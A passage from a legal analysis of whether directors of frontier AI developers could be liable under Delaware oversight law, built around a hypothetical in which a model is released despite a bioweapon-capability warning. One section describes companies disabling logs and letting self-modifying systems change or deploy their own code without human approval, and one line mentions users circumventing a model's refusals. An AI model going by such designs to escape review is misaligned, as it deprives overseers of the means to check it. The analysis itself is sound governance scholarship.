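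A shareholder could reply that these cases involved money and data, and that a chance of mass death is different from an ordinary business risk. Citigroup's investors had bought shares in a bank that took risks, whereas the victims of a pathogen would not have agreed to any risk. This is a good moral argument, and a judge might be receptive to it after a disaster. However, Delaware judges have treated safety differently from business risk mostly in cases where a safety law applied. Without such a law, the judge would have to decide how much danger is too much, and Chandler and Glasscock left that kind of decision to directors.

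### Directors who chose to break the law

In April 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders accused the company's directors and officers of causing it to willfully disregard safety regulations. Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote in 2011 that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware company while knowingly having it seek profit by breaking the law, even if they honestly expect shareholders to gain.

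The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claims in 2017, after a merger had ended their right to sue, according to an entry under the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* tag. Judges still use Strine's rule, however. Larkin and colleagues find the same distinction in the 2026 Boeing opinion, under which directors may use their judgment about business risks but have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations.

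Delay in complying with the law can be enough to suggest bad faith. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), shareholders of Regions, a bank, sued over overdraft fees that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found illegal. The bureau concluded that the bank could have stopped charging the fees in 2019 but intentionally delayed complying. The Delaware Court of Chancery treated that finding as support for an inference of bad faith. The defendants asked for an immediate appeal, arguing that the ruling conflicted with other decisions, but the trial judge disagreed, according to a later Delaware Supreme Court order. A frontier developer's board could face a similar claim if it knew that a legally required safeguard was not working and kept giving managers another quarter to fix it.

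Under the rulings on business risk and law-breaking, directors who knowingly skip a required safety report act in bad faith, even if the report would have changed nothing, while directors who lawfully accept a 5% chance of thousands of deaths may be protected. The main reason for this odd result is that a judge can recognize a broken law without estimating a risk, and legislators are better placed to decide how much danger the public should bear. For frontier AI, however, legislators have mostly left that decision to the developers.

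### One board meeting with four outcomes

In the bioweapon-warning example, much depends on how the directors respond. The four versions below have the same test result, release and deaths, and differ only in what the board does. The rulings in the table are predictions of how a court would decide a motion to dismiss.

| What the board does | Rule that applies | Probable ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Hears everything, debates it and approves a lawful release | Business judgment rule | The court dismisses the suit |
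| Hears the warning and never follows up | Oversight claim for ignoring a red flag | The suit goes ahead if the records show no response |
| Arranges not to hear the results | Oversight claim for having no working reporting system | The suit goes ahead if documents reveal the arrangement |
| Approves a release that it knows is illegal | Massey's rule against unlawful profit | The suit goes ahead |

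**The board is fully briefed and approves.** Suppose the directors question the head of testing for two hours, get an outside biologist's opinion, require a filter on dangerous biology questions and then vote to release the model. No director has a personal stake in the decision. The Court of Chancery considered a similarly careful process in a 2025 case about the pay of The Trade Desk's chief executive. It required the shareholders to show scienter, a guilty state of mind, and deferred to "unconflicted fiduciaries who showed up and took steps to make a reasoned decision", as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Dismisses Derivative Challenge to The Trade Desk CEO’s Compensation Award* (2025).

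In 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the payments company Block's purchase of the music service TIDAL. The court emphasized that Delaware law protects even a terrible decision if the board made it in good faith, according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Once Again Confirms Delaware’s Deference*.

The shareholder's best remaining argument might come from ordinary criminal law. Many states make it a crime to endanger other people's lives recklessly, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If releasing the model was such a crime, the directors could not lawfully choose to do it, and Massey's rule would apply even without an AI statute. But to find the risk unjustifiable, a judge would have to weigh the model's benefits against its dangers. The business judgment rule normally leaves that to the board, so a court would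 probably want a clearer violation.

Suppose the head of testing warns the board, and the directors move on to the budget and never raise the subject again. In *Caremark*, Allen distinguished a bad decision by a board from an "unconsidered failure" to act. The business judgment rule can protect directors who deliberately chose to do nothing, but not directors who never made a choice.

*Hughes v. Hu*, a 2020 case about the electric-vehicle parts maker Kandi Technologies, is a useful precedent for the shareholder. According to the Stanford Law School post, auditors warned Kandi's audit committee for years about irregular related-party transactions and weak financial reporting, and the committee failed to act. The court would not accept the outward signs of oversight as a defense. If an AI company's board ignored warnings for several quarters, it would look much like Kandi's. A single warning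 two days before release would make a weaker case, because the directors could say they had no time to follow up.

The directors might also claim that they had silently considered the risk and accepted it. Minutes of a real discussion would support the claim that they accepted it, and could bring the directors under the protection of the business judgment rule. A developer's lawyers can therefore easily reduce the directors' exposure to liability by making sure the board discusses the risk and records its reasons, even if it then changes nothing about the model.

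**The board arranges not to be told.** Suppose the chair asks the head of testing to give the results only to the company's lawyers and to keep them out of the board papers. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in a general analysis of people who avoid information, set three conditions for deliberate avoidance of this kind:

- The information is available at a reasonable cost.
- The decision-maker actively chooses not to get it.
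- The decision-maker fears that other people would get the information and use it in a harmful way.

The paper's example is a patient who refuses a cheap genetic test for Huntington's disease. A patient who only wants to avoid despair does not meet the definition, but the chair does if the worry is that a regulator or a shareholder's lawyer will read the minutes.

Delaware law does not use this definition, but the oversight claim that Holland described in *Stone* covers the same conduct. Similarly, American criminal law often treats a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew it.

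The arrangement would be hard to prove, since people who avoid written warnings will probably also avoid written instructions to withhold them. Without a revealing email or a witness, the shareholder might find only that the board's safety reports were thin, and thin reports would often satisfy the modest test from the Blue Bell case. But SB 53's quarterly reports of employees' concerns would make the arrangement harder to keep up.

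**The board approves a release that it knows is unlawful.** The company's lawyers tell the board that releasing the model would violate SB 53 because a safeguard promised in the company's framework is not working. The largest possible fine is $1 million, and a six-week delay would cost $200 million in sales. Massey's rule forbids directors to break the law even when, as here, doing so would be more profitable. The exculpation clause would not protect them, because Delaware's statute excludes a "knowing violation of law".

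The directors' best defense would be that SB 53 is new and its meaning unclear, because Laster's reasoning in the Walmart case would protect them if their lawyers had thought the release was probably legal.

### Leaving out logs and approval steps to save money

Many of the choices that make an AI system hard to oversee happen well before a board meeting. The Stanford Law School post gives examples involving systems that modify themselves. A company might turn off permanent logs to improve performance, let a system change itself without a person's approval, or let a model put its own code into use without a second check. Companies do this because thorough monitoring is expensive, takes a lot of computing power, and requires qualified people who are hard to find, according to a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the post cites.

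The post concludes from these costs that a company that leaves out monitoring to save money has made a rational economic choice, so the failure is deliberate and bad faith should be easier to plead. This argument is stronger than a vague complaint that AI is too complicated to control, because it identifies a specific choice that people made.

Deliberately forgoing a precaution can still be legitimate. Companies often turn down expensive precautions, and weighing cost against benefit is an ordinary business decision. Evidence that the directors considered both the savings and the danger may help them, because it shows that they made a judgment. In the Walmart opioid case, Laster did count the cost of better compliance as a motive, but the law already required Walmart to comply, and saving money is much better evidence of bad faith when a company had a duty to spend it.

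The argument also has to connect the choice to the directors, since an engineer may have turned off the logs without telling the board. The post concedes that a governance failure alone does not show bad faith, and that the case becomes much stronger if someone specifically warned the directors that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and they went ahead without adequate controls. Until then, officers are the more likely defendants, such as the chief technology officer who designed the system. An internal report that self-modification had begun erasing logs could be a red flag for such an officer, who would then have to tell the board.

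NIST's findings could help either side. The shareholder could argue that the gap was predictable and that the board should have asked about it. The directors could answer that everyone in the industry struggled with the same costs and shortages, which makes their gap look less like a conscious breach of duty. NIST's risk-management framework is also voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law merely by leaving out a control it recommends.

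The argument is stronger for logs than for approval steps. An approval step is a precaution against a dangerous change, and directors have wide freedom to choose precautions. A log helps people find out what happened. If directors knowingly approve a design that destroys the information they need to oversee a central risk, they come close to the failure that Holland described in *Stone*. But they do not need every technical log if they have another reliable way to learn about the danger.

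A decision to save money on storage would prove very little by itself, so a shareholder would do best to plead it as one fact among several. The Court of Chancery took a broad view of bad faith in a 2023 case about the internet company GoDaddy, whose board had allegedly overpaid to settle a liability. Mondaq's *Key Delaware Corporate & Commercial Decisions Of 2023* (2024) reports that the judge relied on a "constellation of factors", including a gap of almost $700 million between what the company paid and its own valuation of the liability. Missing logs might be similarly persuasive if the board had also received a warning, broken a published promise and rejected a cheap alternative.

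The post urges a company's general counsel to present control of self-improving systems to the board as a compliance and safety obligation. It warns that treating that work as an efficiency project makes the case look more like SolarWinds, where the shareholders lost. The advice is good for safety, but a lawyer concerned only with protecting the directors might prefer that the board treat the subject as ordinary business risk.

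### Whether the meaning of bad faith is changing

All of this depends on what "bad faith" means, which scholars still dispute. In Legal Theory Blog's *Yosifon on Escaping Bad Faith* (2026), the law professor David Yosifon observes that directors' liability increasingly depends on bad faith, even though its meaning remains unclear. He turns to the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre to help clarify it.

Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, offered a more orderly account in his October 2026 paper *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith*. He identifies four forms of bad faith: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, breach of the oversight duty, and waste. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rhee on a Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (2026), all four rest on the principle that a wrongful act must come with a guilty state of mind, as in tort and criminal law.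 Rhee argues that this state of mind is knowledge of what makes the act wrongful, and that a plaintiff need not prove intent to harm.

Some directors may believe that they are helping the world by releasing a dangerous AI model before a less careful rival does. Under Rhee's theory, their good motives would not protect them if they knew the release broke the law. The theory is less useful against directors who knowingly take a lawful risk, because the shareholder still has to show that taking the risk was wrongful.

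Rhee also separates private bad faith, which harms the company's interest in making a profit, from public bad faith, which harms its interest in obeying society's rules. A knowing violation of SB 53 would fit the public category, even if it made the company richer. However, Rhee is proposing a way to understand the cases, and Delaware courts have not adopted it. In *Good Faith in Corporate Law*, Licht puts more weight on the relationship between the people involved and argues that fiduciaries, such as directors, should be held to a subjective standard of good faith. Under that standard, a director who honestly but foolishly thought a test result was harmless would have a good defense.

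The Delaware Supreme Court may soon add to the definition. In October 2026, Laster temporarily blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A special committee had held eighteen meetings and produced hundreds of pages of minutes and presentations. But National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* reports that its members had used disappearing messages, and that after one founder said he "loved" a particular structure, the committee pursued only that one. Laster found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders rather than to advance the company's interests (Rutz, 2026, *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*).

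Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) complain in *Corporate boards’ loss of faith in Delaware’s elusive new 'good faith' contrivance* that the ruling leaves boards unsure what good faith requires. They disclose that the Cloudflare committee had hired them to present their research. Their complaint is partly fair because a thorough process did not protect the committee. But the evidence about private messages and pressure from the founders was unusual, and careful minutes should still protect most boards. A frontier developer's directors should worry more if they approved a dangerous release mainly because a powerful founder had threatened to resign.

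The Court of Chancery sent the case up for early review, and the Delaware Supreme Court accepted the appeal in November 2026. Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026) says the questions for the court are whether the "Disney standard" still applies and whether to judge the directors' good faith as a group or one by one. The Disney standard comes from a 2006 ruling about a Disney executive's severance pay. It covers directors who act for a purpose other than the company's interests, who intend to break the law, or who intentionally ignore a known duty.

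The appeal is about a different part of corporate law from oversight. A 2025 statute protects certain deals involving conflicts of interest if disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Rutz (2026) explains in *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control* that the issue is whether the long-standing test remains valid under the revised law. The justices could answer that by interpreting the statute alone, which would leave oversight claims as they are.

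A broader opinion could matter more, because Holland used the Disney standard when he defined bad faith for oversight claims in *Stone*. If the court rewrote the standard for all purposes, it could change what a shareholder must prove against a board that ignored a warning about a dangerous model. Whether directors are judged individually would probably matter less, since oversight plaintiffs already have to show which directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

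## Safety frameworks and board committees as defence and as evidence

A developer's published safety framework usually names capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. After a disaster, the directors' lawyers would rely on the framework, and on the minutes of any safety committee, to get a shareholder's suit dismissed.

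If the shareholder says the board had no reporting system, the directors can answer that the framework was the system and that the committee received its results. This will usually be enough, because the law requires only a good-faith attempt to set up such a system. If the shareholder says the board ignored a warning, having a committee proves much less, and the directors need records showing that they discussed the warning and that somebody acted on it. In 2026, records of this kind won Boeing's directors a dismissal, while the directors of the real-estate company eXp World Holdings had little such evidence.

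### Boeing before and after its reforms

Boeing's directors have faced two oversight suits before the same judge. The first followed two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to the complaint, as quoted in Sidley's *The In re* (2021), "no committee [was] charged with direct responsibility to monitor airplane safety", although an audit committee had a general duty to oversee risk. The board also had no regular procedure for hearing about red flags. After the judge let the case go ahead, the parties settled for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, and a set of reforms.

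Those reforms produced much of the evidence in the second suit. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a new Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Managers reported to the committee on safety risks, recent incidents and employees' concerns, and aimed to tell directors about a significant incident within 24 hours or as soon as they reasonably could. The audit committee monitored compliance with aviation rules and with a 2021 agreement under which the Justice Department had deferred prosecuting Boeing.

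On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. A supplier had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers had removed four bolts and opened the plug, but they never put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and nobody inspected the work or recorded the removal.

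The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft, capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX and alleged 97 failures to comply with its requirements. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company later agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the families of the crash victims.

Public pension funds from Oklahoma and Ohio sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026), the funds argue that a new failure after reforms should bring stiffer liability. This theory has some appeal, because Boeing's directors had more reason than most to know the harm poor oversight could cause. But the reforms had also left a long record of directors paying attention.

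The funds obtained board papers before suing and filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports, presentations and updates from a three-year period. They argued that nearly every update about manufacturing risk was a red flag. Zurn required much more. A red flag must warn directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious damage, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern misconduct similar to whatever caused the loss. The reports fell short for several reasons:

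| What the board papers reported | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| An inexperienced workforce, repairs to defective parts, and work done out of sequence | These were business risks, and did not show that Boeing was breaking the law |
| FAA letters of investigation and formal compliance actions | The complaint did not show that directors knew these concerned records of removed parts |
| Employees wrongly certifying that they had completed a manufacturing step | Managers were working on the problem and telling directors what they were doing |
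| Debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against staff | The complaint did not connect these problems to the door plug |

The false certifications are the most useful of these for a frontier developer. In 2023, managers told the directors that the rate of noncompliance had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still found no red flag, because managers had looked for root causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified the work instructions. An AI developer's directors could make a similar argument if users kept finding ways around a model's refusals while engineers kept trying to stop them. A court might be less patient if the failing safeguard were the only thing preventing a user from getting help with a pathogen, since several other things usually have to go wrong before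 a false certification leads to a crash.

The funds also invoked Massey's rule against seeking profit by breaking the law, accusing the board of approving production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. This claim failed because the funds did not allege that the targets themselves were illegal, and because Boeing had repeatedly delayed production increases when problems arose. An AI company that had sometimes postponed a launch for safety reasons would have similar evidence in its favor.

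Zurn also worried about what boards would learn from a ruling for the funds. She wrote that treating thorough reports as proof of guilt would turn them "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Directors who feared this would have a reason to ask for fewer reports. Sidley used almost the same words in the headline of a post listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog on November 23, 2026, so the post is almost certainly about the August ruling rather than a new case.

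The ruling does not let directors protect themselves simply by collecting reports, because the judge looked at what the board had learned from each group of reports and how managers had responded. A shareholder who could point to one clear, unanswered warning might have a stronger case than the funds had with 95 pages.

The court dismissed the entire suit with prejudice at this stage, according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm defended the directors. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as possibly narrowing the law, while Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes it as reaffirming that directors owe a good-faith effort and need not be infallible. Wachtell Lipton's reading seems more accurate, since the opinion takes nearly every step from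 an earlier case.

### Responses that changed almost nothing

eXp World Holdings runs a real-estate brokerage whose agents earn a share of the revenue from agents they recruit. A public pension fund alleged that two of its top agents had drugged and raped other agents at company events, and that the board had known and had done almost nothing. McCormick (2026), in *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*, refused to dismiss the claims against the directors.

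eXp had plenty of policies. It had an ethics code, an anonymous hotline, a promise to investigate every report of harassment promptly, and a committee of managers that met every two weeks to deal with compliance. None of the written policies, however, expressly said how a report of sexual misconduct should reach the board.

According to the complaint, warnings reached the directors. One director, who had heard from 20 agents, raised the matter at two board meetings and relayed outside lawyers' advice to commission an independent investigation. The company had ended one accused agent's contract in September 2020 but kept paying him. It did not suspend the other agent until February 2023, the day after victims sued. The board started an investigation around April 2022 but put company insiders in charge. It adopted none of the director's proposals, and a board committee later decided not to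 renominate her.

McCormick thought these responses were weak enough to suggest that the directors had chosen, in bad faith, not to address the problem. She contrasted them with the boards' responses in cases the directors' lawyers cited. McDonald's board acted within a month of learning about harassment and made changes across the company, and GoPro recalled a defective product within days.

A memo posted on Mondaq about the ruling warns that nominal or superficial action may not be enough. The opinion itself says only that a response does not protect directors when it was plausibly nominal, deliberately slow and accompanied by concealment. The eXp complaint alleged all three, so a board that made a feeble but open attempt to deal with a warning might still get the case against it dismissed.

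The ruling also makes it riskier to keep warnings out of the minutes. The directors argued that nobody could infer they had known about sexual misconduct, because the minutes of their early meetings did not mention it. McCormick rejected this because emails and the director who had spoken up suggested otherwise.

In the bioweapon-warning example, suppose the board asks the team responsible for the launch to review its own model. The team writes a reassuring memo, the directors ask nothing more, and the company releases the model on schedule. The directors would have a response on file, but it would look much like eXp's investigation. It would look worse if a large bonus for the chief executive depended on the release date, because eXp's chairman and chief executive allegedly earned money from the accused agents' sales.

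### What reaches the boards of the leading developers

OpenAI has one of the more explicit processes for bringing safety test results to directors. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A group of employees reviews test results and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide what to do. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would hear about safety evaluations before major releases and could delay a launch.

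It would be hard to accuse a board with that arrangement of having no reporting system, but regular briefings would also make it hard for directors to say that nobody had warned them.

OpenAI's structure complicates whom a shareholder could sue. Under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can halt a release, but its chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. In the eXp case, McCormick dismissed an oversight claim against a group of controlling shareholders and noted that no Delaware decision had held that controllers owe oversight duties. She left open a narrow possibility of such a duty where a controller had almost completely taken over the board's work. The foundation's control over releases probably falls short of that. Other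 members of the foundation's board were also company directors when the agreement took effect, so they would owe the oversight duty as directors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. In the versions in force before 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors.

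Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports about the company's models. It dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A shareholder would therefore have fewer firm promises to enforce, but each Risk Report would be a dated account of what the company knew. Directors would find it hard to claim they didn't know about a danger that the company had described in public.

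Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google tests models against thresholds it calls "critical capability levels". In the February 2025 version, plans for dealing with a dangerous model go to internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. These are management bodies, so their work helps Alphabet's directors only if the results reach the board. The results could go to the board committee on risk and compliance that Alphabet agreed to create when it settled an antitrust suit in 2025.

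Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, says the company will stop developing a model that poses a critical risk it cannot reduce, and gives senior managers the main role in reviewing that risk. If the managers' findings reached directors only through a general risk committee, Meta's position would resemble Boeing's before its reforms. The comparison would be weaker because California requires quarterly reports to directors on employees' concerns.

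All four companies could probably show that they had tried to build a reporting system. Google and Meta would have more difficulty defending themselves if the evidence showed that their systems reported only to senior management, because the court in Blue Bell looked for an effort by the board itself.

### How a framework can help the shareholder

The pension funds suing Boeing could not show that any particular report had required the board to act. A safety framework can make this much easier for plaintiffs to show, because the company decides in advance which test results require a response.

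Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework not to release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen until a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. On March 3, the head of testing tells the safety committee that the model has this ability and that the filter blocks 80% of such requests. The minutes record both facts, and the committee moves on to other business. The company releases the model on March 10, and someone later uses it to make a pathogen.

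With the framework and one page of minutes, the shareholder can show what the company had promised, when the directors learned that the company was not ready, and that they did nothing. The warning also concerns the danger that later killed people, and it would pass most of the tests that the Boeing reports failed.

If a statute such as California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, the shareholder could also use Massey's rule. Without such a statute, the framework is only company policy, and ignoring it is weaker evidence of bad faith.

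The directors could try to avoid this by changing the framework first. If they voted on March 5 to lower the requirement to 75%, the release might be lawful, and they could claim the protection of the business judgment rule. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. A change made two days after a bad test result would need an unusually good justification, and the minutes would show whether the directors had one.

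A company's broken promise is not enough by itself to make its directors liable. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken promises it made to the department in 2021, but Zurn dismissed the suit because the complaint did not show that the board papers contained any warning of the breach. Walmart's directors, by contrast, had apparently learned that their company was failing to keep its promises to its regulator. So a shareholder would need to prove both that the developer released the model too early and that its directors knew about the failing filter.

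The directors would also have a defense if managers were seriously trying to fix the filter, as Boeing's managers were trying to fix the problem of false certifications. This defense would be weaker if the framework promised to fix the filter before release, because improving it afterward would not keep that promise.

A company's public promises about safety can also lead investors to sue it for misleading them. Zurn notes that a federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had misled investors about its safety oversight, even though the claims about the oversight itself failed in Delaware. A frontier developer could face similar claims if its framework described safeguards that did not exist, whatever its directors had known.

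### Whether this encourages vague frameworks

Because developers write their own frameworks, they can reduce this risk by promising very little. If the framework in the example had required "appropriate safeguards" instead of a 99% filter, the directors could argue that 80% was appropriate. A developer that sets itself a strict, measurable limit therefore takes on more legal risk than a rival with a vague one, which discourages strict limits even if the public wants them. Companies can also withdraw firm promises, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its framework in 2026, reportedly because of competition rather than fear of being sued.

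A vague safety framework is a poor defense. Boeing's directors won because their board papers contained measurements, corrective plans and progress reports. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for their most important risks, set up a process for escalating and fixing problems, and record their discussions as they happen. Directors whose only evidence was a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" would find it harder to show that they had considered whether the safeguards worked.

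Vague wording would not remove the evidence of the warning either. The head of testing would still remember giving it, and there would probably be test results and emails. eXp's policies contained no numerical thresholds, but the claim against its directors still survived because they had heard serious allegations and changed almost nothing.

This reply is convincing for a claim that directors ignored a warning, but less so for a claim that they knowingly broke the law. A developer could publish loose promises and still give its board detailed internal reports, which would leave the directors with a good record and few commitments to break. That might be reasonably safe if the directors used the reports well, but outsiders would have no clear threshold to hold the company to. Legislators could remove much of the advantage of loose promises by setting some of the thresholds themselves.

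## How harm to outsiders becomes a loss to the company

A shareholder could prove that a frontier developer's directors ignored a clear warning in bad faith and still recover very little, because the claim belongs to the company and the court will ask what the directors' failure cost the company. In the bioweapon-warning example, the deaths count toward that loss only to the extent that they lead to judgments, fines, lost customers or other costs for the developer.

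### Whose loss counts

In *Tooley et al. v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jennette, Inc. et al.*, Chief Justice Veasey (2004) set out the test Delaware courts use to decide whether a claim belongs to the company or to its shareholders. Courts should ask only who suffered the harm and who would receive any recovery. If the answer is the company, the suit is derivative. In *Tooley*, two shareholders of an investment bank complained that a 22-day delay in its takeover had cost them interest on the cash for their shares. The bank had lost nothing through the delay, so there was no derivative claim. The shareholders had no claim of their own either, because they had no right to earlier payment.

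When lawsuits reduce a developer's cash, its shares lose value, but Veasey treated that kind of loss as an injury to the company that shareholders suffer only because they own it. A shareholder therefore cannot use an oversight suit to recover the lost value of their own shares. The families of the dead, by contrast, have personal claims under injury law, and the Delaware Supreme Court has since explained that the *Tooley* test does not apply to claims that belong to a plaintiff personally. The shareholder's suit depends heavily on the outcome of the families' suits, because if the families recover nothing from the developer, the developer has a smaller loss to recover from its directors.

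In a catastrophe, many shareholders would lose more on their other investments than on their stake in the developer. A pension fund might have $100 million in the developer and $9.9 billion spread across the rest of the economy. If a pandemic halved the developer's value and cut everything else by 5%, the fund would lose $50 million on the developer and $495 million elsewhere.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued over that wider loss. He pointed out that institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares and that most of them were diversified. He argued that the directors should therefore manage Meta for the good of the whole economy, and that they had instead raised its profits by harming teenagers' mental health and public debate. Laster (2024) dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company,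 not as owners of a wider portfolio.

McRitchie also alleged that Meta's board breached its oversight duty by having no system for monitoring the damage the company did to its own investors' portfolios, but this claim failed with the rest. So a developer's board does not breach its oversight duty merely because it tracks dangers to the company and ignores harm that the company will never have to pay for. A statute such as SB 53 can change this by requiring the company to assess that harm.

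Laster took the problem of harm to outsiders seriously. Economists call a cost that a business imposes on others a negative externality, and he gave the example of a factory that saves money by polluting its neighborhood. He thought regulation should deal with such costs, and called Delaware corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities". Companies can incorporate in any state, so they could leave Delaware if its courts tried to regulate pollution. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that a Delaware judge would count public deaths, however many, as part of the company's loss.

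The ruling does not force directors to ignore the public. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) interprets the law as letting boards reduce harm to outsiders if they choose. Founders can also write a different duty into the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware's statute, those people cannot enforce this balancing requirement against the directors, and the requirement does not turn their injuries into losses to the company.

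### A formula for the company's loss

Outside harm can cost a company money in several ways. Victims win judgments or negotiate settlements, and regulators impose fines. Customers leave, or a government orders a product off the market. Lawyers and technical experts charge for investigations that may last years. A simple formula puts these together:

**L = tH + F + R**

L is the company's loss and H is the harm to outsiders, both in dollars. The fraction t is the share of that harm the law makes the company pay for, including through settlements. F is fines, including the cost of investigations, and R is lost business.

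Suppose misuse of a model causes $10 billion of harm, tort law makes the developer pay for 10% of it, fines come to $0.1 billion, and the developer loses $2 billion of business. The developer's loss is $1 billion + $0.1 billion + $2 billion = $3.1 billion. The oversight claim doesn't cover the other $9 billion of harm. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers at a time.

| Version of the example | Company's loss | Harm that never enters the claim |
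|---|---|---|
| As above | $3.1 billion | $9 billion |
| The law makes the company pay for half the harm | $7.1 billion | $5 billion |
| No customers leave | $1.1 billion | $9 billion |
| The harm is ten times as large | $12.1 billion | $90 billion |

In the original version, about two thirds of the company's loss comes from departing customers, who would not necessarily leave in proportion to the number of deaths. Each extra dollar of outside harm adds only ten cents to the loss. The directors' exposure may therefore depend more on how customers react than on how many people die. The last row also assumes that the company can pay, which it could not do if the harm exceeded the company's value.

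Even L may overstate the claim, because the shareholder can recover only the part of the loss that the oversight failure caused. Some of the loss might have happened even under an attentive board.

### Why a developer would pay for only part of the harm

The families would have to prove that the developer's model made a difference. Someone who makes a pathogen may have used textbooks, a laboratory job and three chatbots. Courts usually ask whether it is more likely than not that the harm would have been avoided without the defendant's conduct, and this test can give all-or-nothing results. Suppose a model raises a would-be attacker's chance of success from 10% to 15%. Only a third of successful attacks would be due to the model, so a victim of any one attack would probably lose. If the model raised the chance to 25%, the share would be 60%, and the victim might recover full damages.

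Misuse gives the developer another defense, because someone else's deliberate crime can relieve a careless company of responsibility to the victim. That defense is weaker if the company could have foreseen the crime. The head of testing's warning would help the families, since it shows that the developer had been told about this very misuse. The same document could both increase the company's loss and help prove that its directors ignored a red flag.

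It is also unclear how far product liability applies to AI models. This body of law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, in some cases without proof of carelessness. It developed around physical goods such as cars and drugs. A developer may argue that a model provides a service, that its answers are speech, or that an accurate answer about a pathogen is not a defect.

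The largest exclusion would probably be pure economic loss, meaning financial loss to people who suffered no injury or property damage. Negligence law usually does not compensate it. After a months-long gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood, local businesses sued the gas company for their lost trade, and the California Supreme Court rejected the claims in 2019. The judges worried that they would have no sensible way to limit who could recover. In a pandemic, losses from closed restaurants, canceled flights and missed work could easily exceed the medical bills, and the people and businesses that suffered those losses would bear most of them.

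Under these rules, the developer's share of the loss could easily be 10%. If $6 billion of the $10 billion were pure economic loss and the victims recovered a quarter of the remaining $4 billion, the developer would pay $1 billion. Punitive damages could raise that share, and in a small case involving outrageous conduct, a company might pay more than the harm it caused.

### AI injury law in late 2026

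By the autumn of 2026, there were many lawsuits over chatbots but few rulings on whether their makers were liable. In the best-known early decision, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so no jury tested that distinction. It would be hard to apply in a pathogen case, because the families would complain about both a missing filter and the information that got through.

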